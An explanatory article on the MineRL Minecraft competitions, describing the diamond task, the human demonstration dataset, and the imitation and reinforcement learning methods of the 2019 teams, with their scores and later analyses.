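# The MineRL competitions: learning Minecraft from human demonstrations and human feedback

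## The diamond task and the recordings of human play

The MineRL competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Teams trained software agents to play the video game Minecraft, and the organisers gave them a large library of recordings of people playing it. In the Diamond contests (2019 to 2021), an agent had to obtain a diamond and received a numerical reward for each step on the way. In the BASALT contests (2021 and 2022), the tasks had no reward, and human judges compared what the agents did. The recordings, the software and much of the vocabulary date from the Diamond contests.

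Minecraft is a first-person game set in a world of cubic blocks. Players dig up blocks and turn the material into tools and buildings. The game has no fixed objective. It also generates a new landscape for every world, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route. Researchers were most interested in how the items depend on one another. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, count 371 items, many of which a player can get only after getting others, and estimate that one person would need several hundred hours to work through them all. They note that earlier Minecraft research had often reduced the problem to two-dimensional movement or small artificial maps.

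### ObtainDiamond

The contest task, ObtainDiamond, is much closer to the game people play. Each attempt, or episode, starts the agent at a random spot in a random world with no items. The episode ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 frames. A frame is one twentieth of a second of game time, so the limit is 15 minutes. The agent receives one observation and takes one action per frame.

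The contest software's documentation, MineRL's *General Information*, specifies the agent's observations and actions exactly. Each observation consists of a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, counts of 18 kinds of item in the inventory, and the type and wear of the tool the agent is holding. Each action has several parts, which the agent sets together. Eight are on-off keys (forward, back, left, right, jump, sneak, sprint, attack). Two are continuous numbers that turn the camera sideways and up or down by as much as 180 degrees. The other five are menus for choosing an item to craft by hand, craft at a nearby table, smelt, place on the ground or hold. The keys alone allow 256 combinations, and the keys and menus together allow about 1.7 million, not counting camera movements. Crafting is easier than in the real game, where a person drags items around a grid with the mouse, because the agent just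 picks an item such as planks from a menu.

The agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each of twelve items.

| Item | How the agent gets it | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Chop a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at a crafting table | 8 | 19 |
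| Cobblestone | Mine with a pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Craft at a crafting table | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft at a crafting table | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in a furnace | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft at a crafting table | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Mine with an iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The order is not completely rigid, since an agent can make its sticks before or after the table, and the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe. Obtaining the same item again earns no reward. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a wooden pickaxe takes at least three logs, but the second and third bring no reward to signal progress.

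A team's score is the total of these rewards per episode, averaged over many episodes. An agent that builds a furnace and a stone pickaxe every time and then gets stuck scores 99. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in one episode out of ten, and dies without earning any reward in the other nine, scores about 55, even though it has got further along the chain. The diamond alone is worth 65 per cent of the maximum score, while everything up to and including the stone pickaxe is worth 6 per cent.

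People do well on this scale but not perfectly. The human recordings averaged 1,004 points, according to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020), a report by one of the 2019 teams. An episode without a diamond earns at most 547 points, so between 45 and 64 per cent of the recordings must have ended with a diamond. Some recordings run longer than the contest would have allowed, up to 60,000 frames, but experienced players can finish the task within 15 minutes.

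Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020) stress in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* that failure at any one step stops all further progress. An agent that succeeded at each of the twelve steps nine times out of ten would reach the diamond in only 28 per cent of episodes. Diamonds are also rare. The proposal for the first contest, *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* by Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), gives them as 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores in one passage and 20 times rarer than iron in another. It concludes that an agent acting at random has practically no chance of ever finding one, which holds on either figure.

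### Cloning, Q-learning and policy gradients

Nearly everything the teams tried was a variation on three methods. All three can train a policy, which is a rule (here a neural network) that takes what the agent observes and returns an action or a probability for each possible action.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, meaning learning from demonstrations, and a demonstration is a recording of a person's play stored as pairs of what was on the screen and what the person did. Cloning treats these pairs like any other labelled data. The network receives the observation $s$ and has to predict the human's action $a$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

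$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the action the human took. If that probability is 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.01 the loss is 4.6, so training corrects the network most where it gave the human's action a low probability. The method needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to play the game, so it can train on a recording of somebody smelting iron even if it has never found a tree by itself.

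The weakness of cloning is that small errors can compound. The network learns only from situations that people got into, so a mistake may take it into a situation that no recording contains, where it is more likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard statement of the problem. If a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, then over $T$ steps its expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ arises because the first mistake can come at any step, and the other because every later step may also go wrong. For an episode of 18,000 frames, this bound guarantees nothing unless the clone errs less than once per episode on average. The paper's remedy, DAgger, is to let the clone play, ask the expert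 what they would have done in the situations it got into, and add the answers to the training data. Teams in the Diamond contests could not do this, because they were limited to a fixed set of recordings.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning with the logarithmic loss above need not get worse with longer episodes. They assume that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the family of policies the network can represent is not too complex and includes the expert's own. ObtainDiamond meets the first condition, since no episode can earn more than 1,571 however long it lasts. It is harder to assume that the family includes the expert's policy when the "expert" is a crowd of players with different habits and skills. However, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are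 Continuous*, showed that with continuous actions the error of a simple clone can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their theorem is about smooth control systems such as robots, so it applies to Minecraft only by analogy. It is consistent, though, with how contestants handled the camera, the only continuous part of the action. Amiranashvili and colleagues replaced it with fixed turns of 22.5 degrees, and Scheller and colleagues with turns of 30.

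The other two methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Q-learning estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation, namely the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest number. Suppose it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and ends up in situation $s'$. Training reduces the squared gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one:

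$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Each update passes the value of a reward back one step towards the actions that led to it, which is slow in Minecraft. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, also makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 per frame, a reward 1,000 frames away (50 seconds of play) counts for about 0.004 per cent of its full value.

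In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues got Q-learning to work with a neural network that took in raw screen images. An important part of their method was a replay buffer, which stores past steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. The network trains on random draws from the buffer instead of on the latest frames, so it can use each step many times. Consecutive frames are very similar, and random draws give the network more varied examples. They also keep the training data from shifting sharply whenever the agent's behaviour changes. Because Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, MineRL teams could also fill the buffer with steps that a human took.

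Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the widely used method PPO, gives the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights. It is an average over a batch of $N$ of the agent's recent steps, numbered $i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

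The advantage $A_i$ estimates how much better the action was than what the agent could normally expect in that situation. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the others less. The same logarithm appears in behavioural cloning, but cloning raises the probability of whatever the human did, while a policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of what the agent itself did, according to the result. An agent that never receives a reward has no results to learn from. The method also needs a lot of fresh play, because in this basic form, taking many update steps on the same stretch of play often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. PPO limits the size of the change so that the agent can learn more from each batch.

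### The MineRL recordings

The recordings come from a public Minecraft server that Guss and colleagues ran at Carnegie Mellon University. Players found it on the ordinary server lists, gave their consent on a web page and installed a plug-in. On the server they chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to the reward they collected. (In free play, which has no known reward, they earned it for time spent, so that the payment would not push them towards any particular goal.)

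The plug-in stored the packets of data that passed between the player's computer and the server, rather than video of the screen. These packets are enough to reconstruct everything the player saw and did. The researchers could later replay a session from them in a fresh copy of the game, with different textures, lighting or resolution, or with extra labels such as when a player obtained an item. The first release had four versions, in two resolutions and two sets of textures. Because sessions could be replayed in this way, the contest organisers could keep back a version of both the game and the recordings that no team had seen.

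Each version holds over 60 million pairs of observation and action, recorded at 20 per second, from 1,002 player sessions. The dataset paper gives the length as "500+ hours", which must be a conservative minimum, since 60 million frames at that rate come to about 830 hours. Most of the play is at expert level, which the researchers define as being as fast as people with at least five years of Minecraft experience. However, MineRL's *Downloading and Sampling The Dataset* warns that some demonstrations are suboptimal and that others may contain software bugs, server errors or deliberate mischief.

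Most of the recordings are of simpler tasks, which the organisers also supplied as practice environments:

- In Treechop the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns 1 point per log, up to 64.
- In Navigate it follows a compass to a goal about 64 metres away. One variant pays only on arrival, and another pays for every bit of distance gained.
- ObtainIronPickaxe is the diamond task without its last step. People typically finish it in under ten minutes.
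- Two more tasks ask for cooked meat and for a bed, and Survival is the ordinary open-ended game.

Mao and colleagues count only 211 recordings of ObtainDiamond itself. If each lasted the full 15 minutes, they would amount to 3.8 million frames, about 6 per cent of the 60 million in total. The data are therefore scarcest for the end of the chain, where most of the points are. At most a couple of hundred recordings show an agent how to look for diamonds, and perhaps half of them end in success. The early steps have far more examples, because Treechop covers the first step and ObtainIronPickaxe covers all but the last.

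The recordings were still clearly useful. In the first tests by Guss and colleagues, on Treechop, a behavioural clone gathered an average of 44 logs in its best stretch of 100 episodes, while a Q-learning agent without demonstrations gathered fewer than 4, about as many as an agent pressing keys at random. The clone's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 logs, and people gathered all 64. Parts of the dataset are still available in *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024), a public backup of 8.6 gigabytes.

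### Why the organisers wanted agents to learn from little play

By 2019 reinforcement learning had produced programs that could beat leading human players at Go and StarCraft II, but the organisers were concerned about how much practice this took. Guss and colleagues list the figures in their proposal. Well-known methods needed between 44 million and more than 200 million frames to reach human level on simple Atari 2600 games. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used over 11,000 years of play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, and AlphaStar used 200 years of StarCraft II. The amount of practice was still increasing. Scheller and colleagues note that the best Atari agent at the time of the first contest had used 20 billion frames.

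The proposal raises two objections to training on this scale. First, few groups can pay for the computers it takes. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) write in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a shrinking share of the field could even reproduce the leading results, let alone improve on them. Second, it is hard to use outside games. A self-driving car cannot practise for 200 years on real roads, and the organisers did not think simulators were accurate enough to replace them.

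Human demonstrations were the obvious way to reduce the practice an agent needed, and they had already worked in simple games and some robot tasks. But large systems still needed a lot of practice even with demonstrations. AlphaStar, for example, started from recordings of human games and then needed two centuries of play. It was still unclear how far an agent could get by learning mostly from recordings, so the Diamond contests gave every team the same 60 million recorded frames and limited its agent to eight million frames of its own play, 1/2,500 of the number the best Atari agent had used.

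## 2019: the first competition, its rules and its winner

More than 1,000 people registered for the first MineRL competition, according to *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, Microsoft's post announcing the second. The organisers wanted to find the best way of training an agent under tight limits. They could not do that by scoring only finished agents, because nobody can tell from a finished agent how much practice it had or how many failed attempts came before it. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) add in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* that research results often depend on undocumented changes to the code and on random seeds chosen to show a method at its best. The organisers therefore collected the teams' training code and ran it themselves. They did this retraining only for the finalists because it takes a lot of computer time.

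### Two rounds

Round 1 was open to everyone. Teams trained agents on their own computers, and the organisers scored the agents as submitted. The ten best teams went on to round 2, in which they submitted only training code. The organisers ran each team's code up to five times.

Most of the round 2 rules were meant to ensure that an agent's skill came from the organisers' training run. Every network started from random weights, so nothing it had learned on a team's computers could carry over. A team might still have hidden a trained network among its code, so the organisers deleted all files over 4 MB. At the usual four bytes per weight, a file of that size holds about a million weights, so a small network could have stayed under the limit. In their proposal, Guss and colleagues had also planned to read the finalists' code.

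The organisers also tried to stop teams from building agents around the details of Minecraft. They gave the game new textures and altered the recordings to match. An agent programmed to walk towards a particular shade of brown would no longer find any trees, but a network trained on the altered recordings could learn what trees now looked like. They also perturbed the actions, which made it risky to rely on a fixed sequence of key presses. The proposal bans hand-written policies, even as one component of an agent. Teams could use only the supplied recordings and did not know which worlds their agents would be tested in.

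Everyone's code ran on the same hardware, so that no team could win by renting more of it. The proposal specifies a machine with six processor cores and a single graphics processor, an NVIDIA P100. It limits training to four days, but Milani and colleagues, writing after the contest, give the limit as six. The organisers may have extended it, since they changed other parts of the plan too. The proposal has 20 finalists, while the contest had ten, and it sets the file-size limit at 15 MB and later 30 MB. Even at four days per run, ten teams with five attempts each could use 200 days of computer time.

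The strictest rule limited an agent to eight million frames of practice, which is about 444 full episodes of 18,000 frames each, or 111 hours of play. The supplied recordings contained 7.5 times as much play.

### The ranking

The team CDS won round 2 with a score of 61.61, but no agent obtained a diamond. The team mc_rl came second with 42.41, using imitation alone, and i4DS came third with 40.80, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The ninth-place team scored 7.87. AIcrowd, the platform that ran the submissions, lists the same scores for the top two on its contest page, *NeurIPS 2019 : MineRL Competition*.

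The winning score is 4 per cent of the maximum of 1,571. It is well below the 99 points an agent would average by making a furnace and a stone pickaxe in every episode, so the winner must have fallen short of that stage in at least 38 per cent of its episodes.

Milani and colleagues compared the methods of the top nine teams. Seven used the human recordings. Six built hierarchical agents, in which a controller switches between sub-policies as the task moves from stage to stage. All nine reduced the set of actions. This was almost unavoidable, because the keys and menus allow about 1.7 million combinations, and an agent limited to eight million frames could not have tried each one even five times.

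But deciding which actions to keep or where to divide the task takes some knowledge of Minecraft, which the rules were supposed to keep out. A team can still build its knowledge of the game into the training code, although Houghton and colleagues write that retraining prevents teams from hand-crafting policies. Retraining does make it hard to submit a finished script. In 2020 the organisers hid the meaning of the actions and observations, and Microsoft says they did so because of the hierarchical methods used in 2019.

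About 40 per cent of the entries used example code that the company Preferred Networks had written for the contest. The examples included behavioural cloning, PPO and Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which the winners started from.

### A chain of subgoals from the recordings

*Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning agent, which the team entered as HDQfD. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further and renames it ForgER. The main ideas are the same in both versions.

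The method first divides the task into subgoals taken from the recordings. It tracks when each item appears in the player's inventory and merges successive items of the same kind into one entry with a quantity. One recording gives a chain that begins with 6 logs, 24 planks, 1 crafting table, 4 sticks and 1 wooden pickaxe, and ends with an iron pickaxe. The contest rewards only the first log, but the chain sets a target of six, and ForgER adds an internal reward of 1 for each log the agent collects.

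Players collect items in different orders, so the recordings together form a graph of subgoals. An arrow links one subgoal to another if players went from the first to the second, and its weight depends on how often they did. ForgER must simplify this graph into a tree before training, partly by rules of thumb. For the diamond task, the tree is a single chain, which one recording can supply.

The chain also contains the crafting commands that players gave between one item and the next. For each subgoal, a neural network moves the agent, turns the camera and digs, while at the same time a simple routine issues the crafting commands in the order they appear in the chain. The agent therefore does not have to discover by trial and error that planks come before a crafting table.

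The network picks from only ten actions, each lasting four frames, so it makes two million decisions over the whole sample budget. All ten actions include the attack key, which is also used for chopping and digging. To train on the recordings, the team had to translate them into these ten actions. For every four frames, they added up the camera movement, took the most frequent setting of each key, and chose the first action in the list that fitted. This loses much of what the player did. If a player turns right by 10 degrees, looks up by 5 and runs forward, the translated recording has the player turning right by 5 degrees and attacking.

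### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Each subgoal has its own Q-network, which estimates the future reward for each of the ten actions. The obvious way to train such a network on human play is to put the recordings into the replay buffer and run ordinary Q-learning on them. Guss and colleagues tried this before the contest. In Treechop, pre-training on the recordings raised their Q-learning agent's haul only from 3.7 logs per episode to 4.2, far short of the behavioural clone's. (It did help in Navigate, where it raised the reward from 56 to 95 in the variant that pays for every bit of progress.)

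Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, explain why this can go wrong. A recording shows only what followed from the action the player took, so the network's estimates for other actions stay more or less arbitrary, and some are far too high. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next situation as its target, so it tends to pick out the overestimates and pass them back to earlier situations. An agent playing the game would eventually try an overrated action and correct the estimate, but it cannot do this during pre-training.

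Their method, DQfD, trains the network on a sum of four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{one-step}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{ten-step}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{weights}}$$

The factors $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. In both DQfD and ForgER, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are 1 and $\lambda_3$ is 0.00001.

The term $L_{\text{one-step}}$ is the squared gap used in ordinary Q-learning, except that the current network selects the best next action and an older copy of the network estimates that action's value. This reduces overestimation.

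The term $L_{\text{ten-step}}$ measures a similar gap over $n$ steps, with $n$ set to ten. Its target is the reward over those ten steps plus the best estimated value at the end of them:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

One update can thus pass a reward back ten steps instead of one. Since each of ForgER's steps lasts four frames, ten steps cover two seconds of play. The term $L_{\text{weights}}$ penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising a small set of recordings.

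The remaining term, $L_{\text{margin}}$, is the large-margin loss. It makes the agent imitate:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the human took. The margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for that action and a fixed positive number for every other action (0.8 in DQfD, 0.4 in ForgER). The loss is zero only if the human's action has a higher value than every other action by at least the margin. With a margin of 0.8, suppose the network gives the human's action a value of 2.0 and the next best action 1.5. Adding the margin to the second value gives 2.3, so the loss is 0.3. Training then pushes the two values apart until the gap is 0.8. This keeps down the arbitrary estimates for actions that no player took. It also makes the agent copy the human, because the agent always picks the action with the highest value.

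The large-margin loss would not be enough by itself, because it compares the actions within a single situation and does not link the values in one situation to those in the next. With this loss alone, the values would not predict future reward, and Q-learning could not build on them once the agent started to play.

Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games, using 5,574 to 75,472 steps of human play per game. Over the first million steps of practice, it did better than the same Q-learning method without recordings in 41 games. On average, the method without recordings needed 83 million steps to catch up, about ten times the MineRL frame budget. When the researchers removed the large-margin loss in two games, the agent started at a much lower level and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step term hurt its early performance almost as much. In 14 games, the agent learned to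 beat the best human recording it had trained on, while pure imitation did so in none.

### Forgetting the human data

DQfD keeps the human steps in its replay buffer permanently and gives them a priority bonus so that it samples them more often. This was a drawback for the Minecraft team, because their recordings had become inaccurate when translated into ten actions. As long as human steps are in the training data, the large-margin loss trains the network to prefer the human's action, even if the agent has learned through practice that another action brings more reward.

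ForgER therefore stores human steps and the agent's own steps in separate buffers, and it sets the share that each contributes to a training batch. It begins with a phase of pure imitation, in which every batch consists of recordings. When the agent starts to play, the human share falls in a straight line to zero:

$$\text{human share in episode } k = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

The number $d$ is the first episode in which batches contain no human steps. With batches of 32 steps and $d$ set to 50, a batch in episode 25 contains 16 human steps, and a batch in episode 50 contains none. The large-margin loss applies only to human steps, so from episode $d$ onwards the agent learns from reward alone.

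Having one network per subgoal also leaves each network with only a small part of the recordings to learn from. ForgER therefore trains each network on recordings from the other subtasks as well. The network for mining cobblestone, for example, trains on recordings of people chopping trees. To keep the network from copying them, ForgER sets the rewards for these borrowed steps to zero and switches off their large-margin loss. The journal version, *Forgetful experience replay in hierarchical reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2021), gives every stored step its own value of $\lambda_2$, which is 1 for the network's own subtask and 0 for borrowed steps. The borrowed steps still count in the Q-learning terms of the loss. The team hoped that the networks would learn skills that every subtask needs, such as getting round obstacles or floating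 up out of water.

They tested the use of borrowed data on a subtask in which the agent had to collect 11 cobblestones. Without this data, the agent took much longer to learn where to find them. However, they ran each version only three times, and the results varied widely.

### Which parts made the difference

In the contest, only the network for collecting logs, the first step in the sequence, practised in the game. The others trained solely on recordings of ObtainIronPickaxe, so the forgetting schedule could affect only the log-collecting network.

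The team's three submissions in round 2 show roughly how much this practice helped. The first learned from recordings alone and scored 20.72. For the second, the log network also played 200 episodes of Treechop and 300 of a variant of ObtainDiamond that rewards every item, including repeats. That submission scored 55.08. The third also increased pre-training from 10,000 steps to 50,000 and scored 61.61. Practice at chopping wood added 34 points, although a log scores only one, because an agent without wood cannot make anything else. The smaller gain from longer pre-training may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single training run.

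The agent scored 61.61 points on the whole task, 6 per cent of the average in the human recordings, so Skrynnik and colleagues were wrong to write in their contest paper that their method let it "play Minecraft at the human level". The claim is roughly true for chopping trees. In their own tests, the agent gathered about 60 of the 64 logs in Treechop after 200 episodes, compared with 50 for PPO after pre-training on the recordings and 150 episodes of practice.

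In the ForgER paper's direct comparison with DQfD on Treechop, ForgER gathered 62 logs and DQfD 49. The paper also maps which parts of the image influenced each network. The ForgER network responded mainly to the crowns of distant trees and the trunks of near ones, while the DQfD network also responded to blocks irrelevant to the task. In one frame, only the ForgER network did not respond to a tree stump. An agent that attacks a stump can dig itself into the ground, and the recordings do not show how to get out. Such maps cover only a handful of images, so they are limited evidence of why the scores differ.

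Another test suggests that complete forgetting mattered less than the comparison with DQfD implies. The team trained agents in Treechop with a coarser set of seven actions and with the usual ten. One version forgot the human data by episode 50, and another kept the human share fixed at 10 per cent. Forgetting worked better with seven actions, but the difference was insignificant with the ten that the contest agent used. Much of the advantage over DQfD may come from using less human data during practice.

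Skrynnik and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, to test how the quality of the demonstrations matters. The demonstrations came from an agent they had already trained. They sorted its episodes into good (100 to 200 points), medium (0 to 100) and poor (−100 to 0, ending in a crash), and ran every setting ten times.

With good demonstrations, gradual forgetting gave the best results. The agent's performance dipped briefly when the demonstrations had almost run out, then rose well above the level it had reached with them. Dropping them right after the imitation phase lost their benefit. DQfD did better with medium demonstrations than with good ones, probably because the medium ones covered a wider range of situations, but gradual forgetting still beat it. Poor demonstrations were useless, and the sooner the agent forgot them, the better it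 did. The right speed of forgetting thus depends on the quality of the data, and the team concludes that it needs tuning for every task.

The paper also reports that on three simple control problems with low-scoring demonstrations, ForgER did worse than POfD, a rival method that uses demonstrations to guide exploration. ForgER did better than POfD when the demonstrations were good but lost quality when translated into a smaller set of actions, as happens in Minecraft.

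### The first diamond, after the contest

In 2020 the team ran a longer test, in which three agents each played 1,000 episodes of ObtainDiamond in the same worlds. The agents were the contest agent, ForgER, and ForgER++, a variant whose chain of subgoals they had modified using rules of thumb. The team could not recreate the contest's conditions, so they retrained the contest agent without limits on time or frames. The results are therefore not contest scores. The table gives the number of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

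| Agent | Log | Wooden pickaxe | Cobblestone | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest agent | 859 | 713 | 687 | 642 | 96 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 57.7 |
| ForgER | 882 | 744 | 730 | 698 | 109 | 48 | 43 | 0 | 74.1 |
| ForgER++ | 867 | 789 | 779 | 751 | 231 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 104.3 |

The contest agent did slightly worse than it had in the contest, so lifting the limits did not visibly help it. Its main difficulty was finding iron. It made a stone pickaxe in 642 of the 1,000 episodes but mined iron ore in only 96. ForgER++ found ore more than twice as often and was also better at turning it into a pickaxe. It beat the contest agent by 47 points, about 38 of which came from iron items and the diamond.

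ForgER++ mined one diamond in 1,000 episodes, the first that any agent from the competition had mined. It did so in one of the 83 episodes in which it had made the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. The diamond added only one point to its average score.

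## 2019: imitation alone, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Milani and colleagues report that the second-placed team, mc_rl, scored 42.41 without using any of its eight million frames, and that the organisers gave it their main research prize for doing so. The third-placed team, i4DS, let its agent practise after imitation, and the team's later tests show why practice could harm an imitating agent more than it helped.

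### A clone that never practised

To keep their network's list of actions manageable, Amiranashvili and colleagues limited the camera to five settings: still, or a turn of 22.5 degrees up, down, left or right. With the eight keys, this gives 1,280 combinations. They cut these to 112 by dropping sneaking and contradictory pairs such as forward and back, and by allowing at most three keys or turns at once. If a player had used more than three, the researchers deleted the less important ones first, starting with sprint and keeping forward, jump and attack the longest. Crafting, placing and holding items brought the total to 130 actions. The agent also jumped constantly except when attacking.

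People turn the camera slowly, over several frames, so when converting the recordings the team counted a turn whenever the player's camera moved more than 11.25 degrees in one direction over the next three frames. A clone has no reward to steer it away from bad behaviour, so it copies failed attempts as readily as successful ones. The team therefore kept only recordings in which the player reached the goal within the time limit. They also removed every frame in which the player did nothing.

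The team's technical report describes a single network for the whole task, although Milani and colleagues class the agent as hierarchical. The agent samples each action at random according to the network's probabilities. The team found this very important, because an agent that always took the most likely action did much worse. One likely reason is that some necessary actions are rare. If the network gives "craft a pickaxe" a probability of 1 per cent per decision, an agent that samples will craft one after about 100 decisions, while an agent that takes the most likely action never will. Sampling can also free an agent stuck in front of an obstacle.

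After the contest, the team tested an improved version on ObtainIronPickaxe, which is the diamond task without its last step and has a maximum score of 547. They trained each version three times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over those runs.

| Network | Changes to the training images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional layers | Flipping | 27.9 ± 2.3 |
| 6 residual blocks | Flipping | 39.2 ± 5.2 |
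| 8 residual blocks | Flipping | 49.7 ± 2.0 |
| 8 residual blocks, doubled width | Flipping | 53.4 ± 7.5 |
| 8 residual blocks | None | 28.8 ± 8.4 |
| 8 residual blocks | Flipping, sharpness | 50.8 ± 6.5 |
| 8 residual blocks | Flipping, contrast | 47.8 ± 1.1 |
| 8 residual blocks | Flipping, fewer colour levels | 42.0 ± 6.7 |
| 8 residual blocks | Flipping, brightness, erased rectangles | 39.9 ± 3.0 |

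A convolutional layer scans the image for local patterns. A residual block is a small group of such layers that adds its result to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. Replacing the small network with the eight-block one raised the score by 78 per cent. Doubling the width added another 7 per cent, which is well within the spread between runs.

Flipping mirrors the image and swaps the left and right actions, so every recorded frame yields a second valid example. Without flipping, the deep network did barely better than the small one. None of the other changes clearly helped, and some probably hurt performance.

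The team also compared ways of training on the recordings and found that the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary cloning did better than DQfD's large-margin loss. Adding DQfD's Q-learning term to the large-margin loss made the result worse. The winning team, CDS, pre-trained its networks with DQfD's losses, and its submission without practice scored 20.72, less than half of mc_rl's result. The two agents differed in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of that gap the loss explains.

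The largest improvement came from adding the Treechop recordings, which contain plenty of tree-cutting but lack the inventory counts that the network takes as input. The team therefore paired each Treechop image with an inventory from a random moment in the other recordings before the player had made planks. The best of three runs then averaged 74.5 points, above CDS's winning score of 61.61, although mc_rl could not use the contest's textures because the organisers had not released them.

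This agent made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in about 1 per cent. It typically failed by getting stuck in a landscape without trees, or by ending up underground without the materials to continue. In at least a fifth of the episodes, it must also have made a stone pickaxe but no furnace, which it needed to smelt iron. If it had made a furnace every time it made a stone pickaxe, its average score would have been above 80.

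### Data choices in the fifth-placed agent

The team UEFDRL also used cloning alone but came fifth, with a score of 17.90. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) attributes some of the team's difficulties to how it handled the data.

The contest's software supplied consecutive frames from each recording, so the examples in a training batch resembled each other and the training loss rose and fell periodically. The team loaded frames into a 500,000-frame buffer and drew batches from it at random. Near the end of training, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.028, compared with 0.114 for a 10,000-frame buffer.

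They also changed the contrast, colour and brightness of the images and added noise, as is common in computer vision. Their first settings varied the contrast by up to 10 per cent, and an agent trained with these settings scored only 6.0 in their own tests. They got consistently better results after reducing the changes until a person could hardly see them.

The agent also had trouble with rare actions, particularly placing the crafting table, which it built reliably but seldom put down. The team had expected the network to neglect every crafting command, because each accounts for only about 0.01 to 0.03 per cent of the frames. But when the agent had the materials for a wooden pickaxe, it chose to make one with a probability consistently above 50 per cent. When the team hard-coded the crafting actions, which the contest did not allow, the scores of three agents rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent.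 All three agents came from the same code and data, so the effect of this weakness varied greatly from run to run.

### Test loss as a poor guide to play

Both teams found that a clone's score depended heavily on when they stopped training it. Kanervisto and colleagues could raise one agent's average score from 9.5 to 13.1 by stopping at a different point. In most supervised learning, researchers stop when the test loss, which is the loss on data the network has not trained on, starts to rise. They take the rise as a sign that the network is memorising its training data.

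Amiranashvili and colleagues found that the test loss, measured on unseen human recordings, rose during training while the agent's play kept improving. A team that followed the usual rule of keeping the version with the lowest test loss would have kept an early, weak agent. Agents from different training runs also played differently despite having almost identical losses.

They explain the rising loss by the variety of human players. Several actions are often sensible. For example, one player may walk round a tree to the left and another to the right. As training goes on, the network can assign a higher probability to one of these actions. If a player not in the training data does something else, the logarithm in the loss produces a large penalty, even though the action the network favoured would have worked just as well. The loss also counts every frame equally, whereas in the game one bad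 action early on can keep the agent from ever reaching the situations it has learned to handle.

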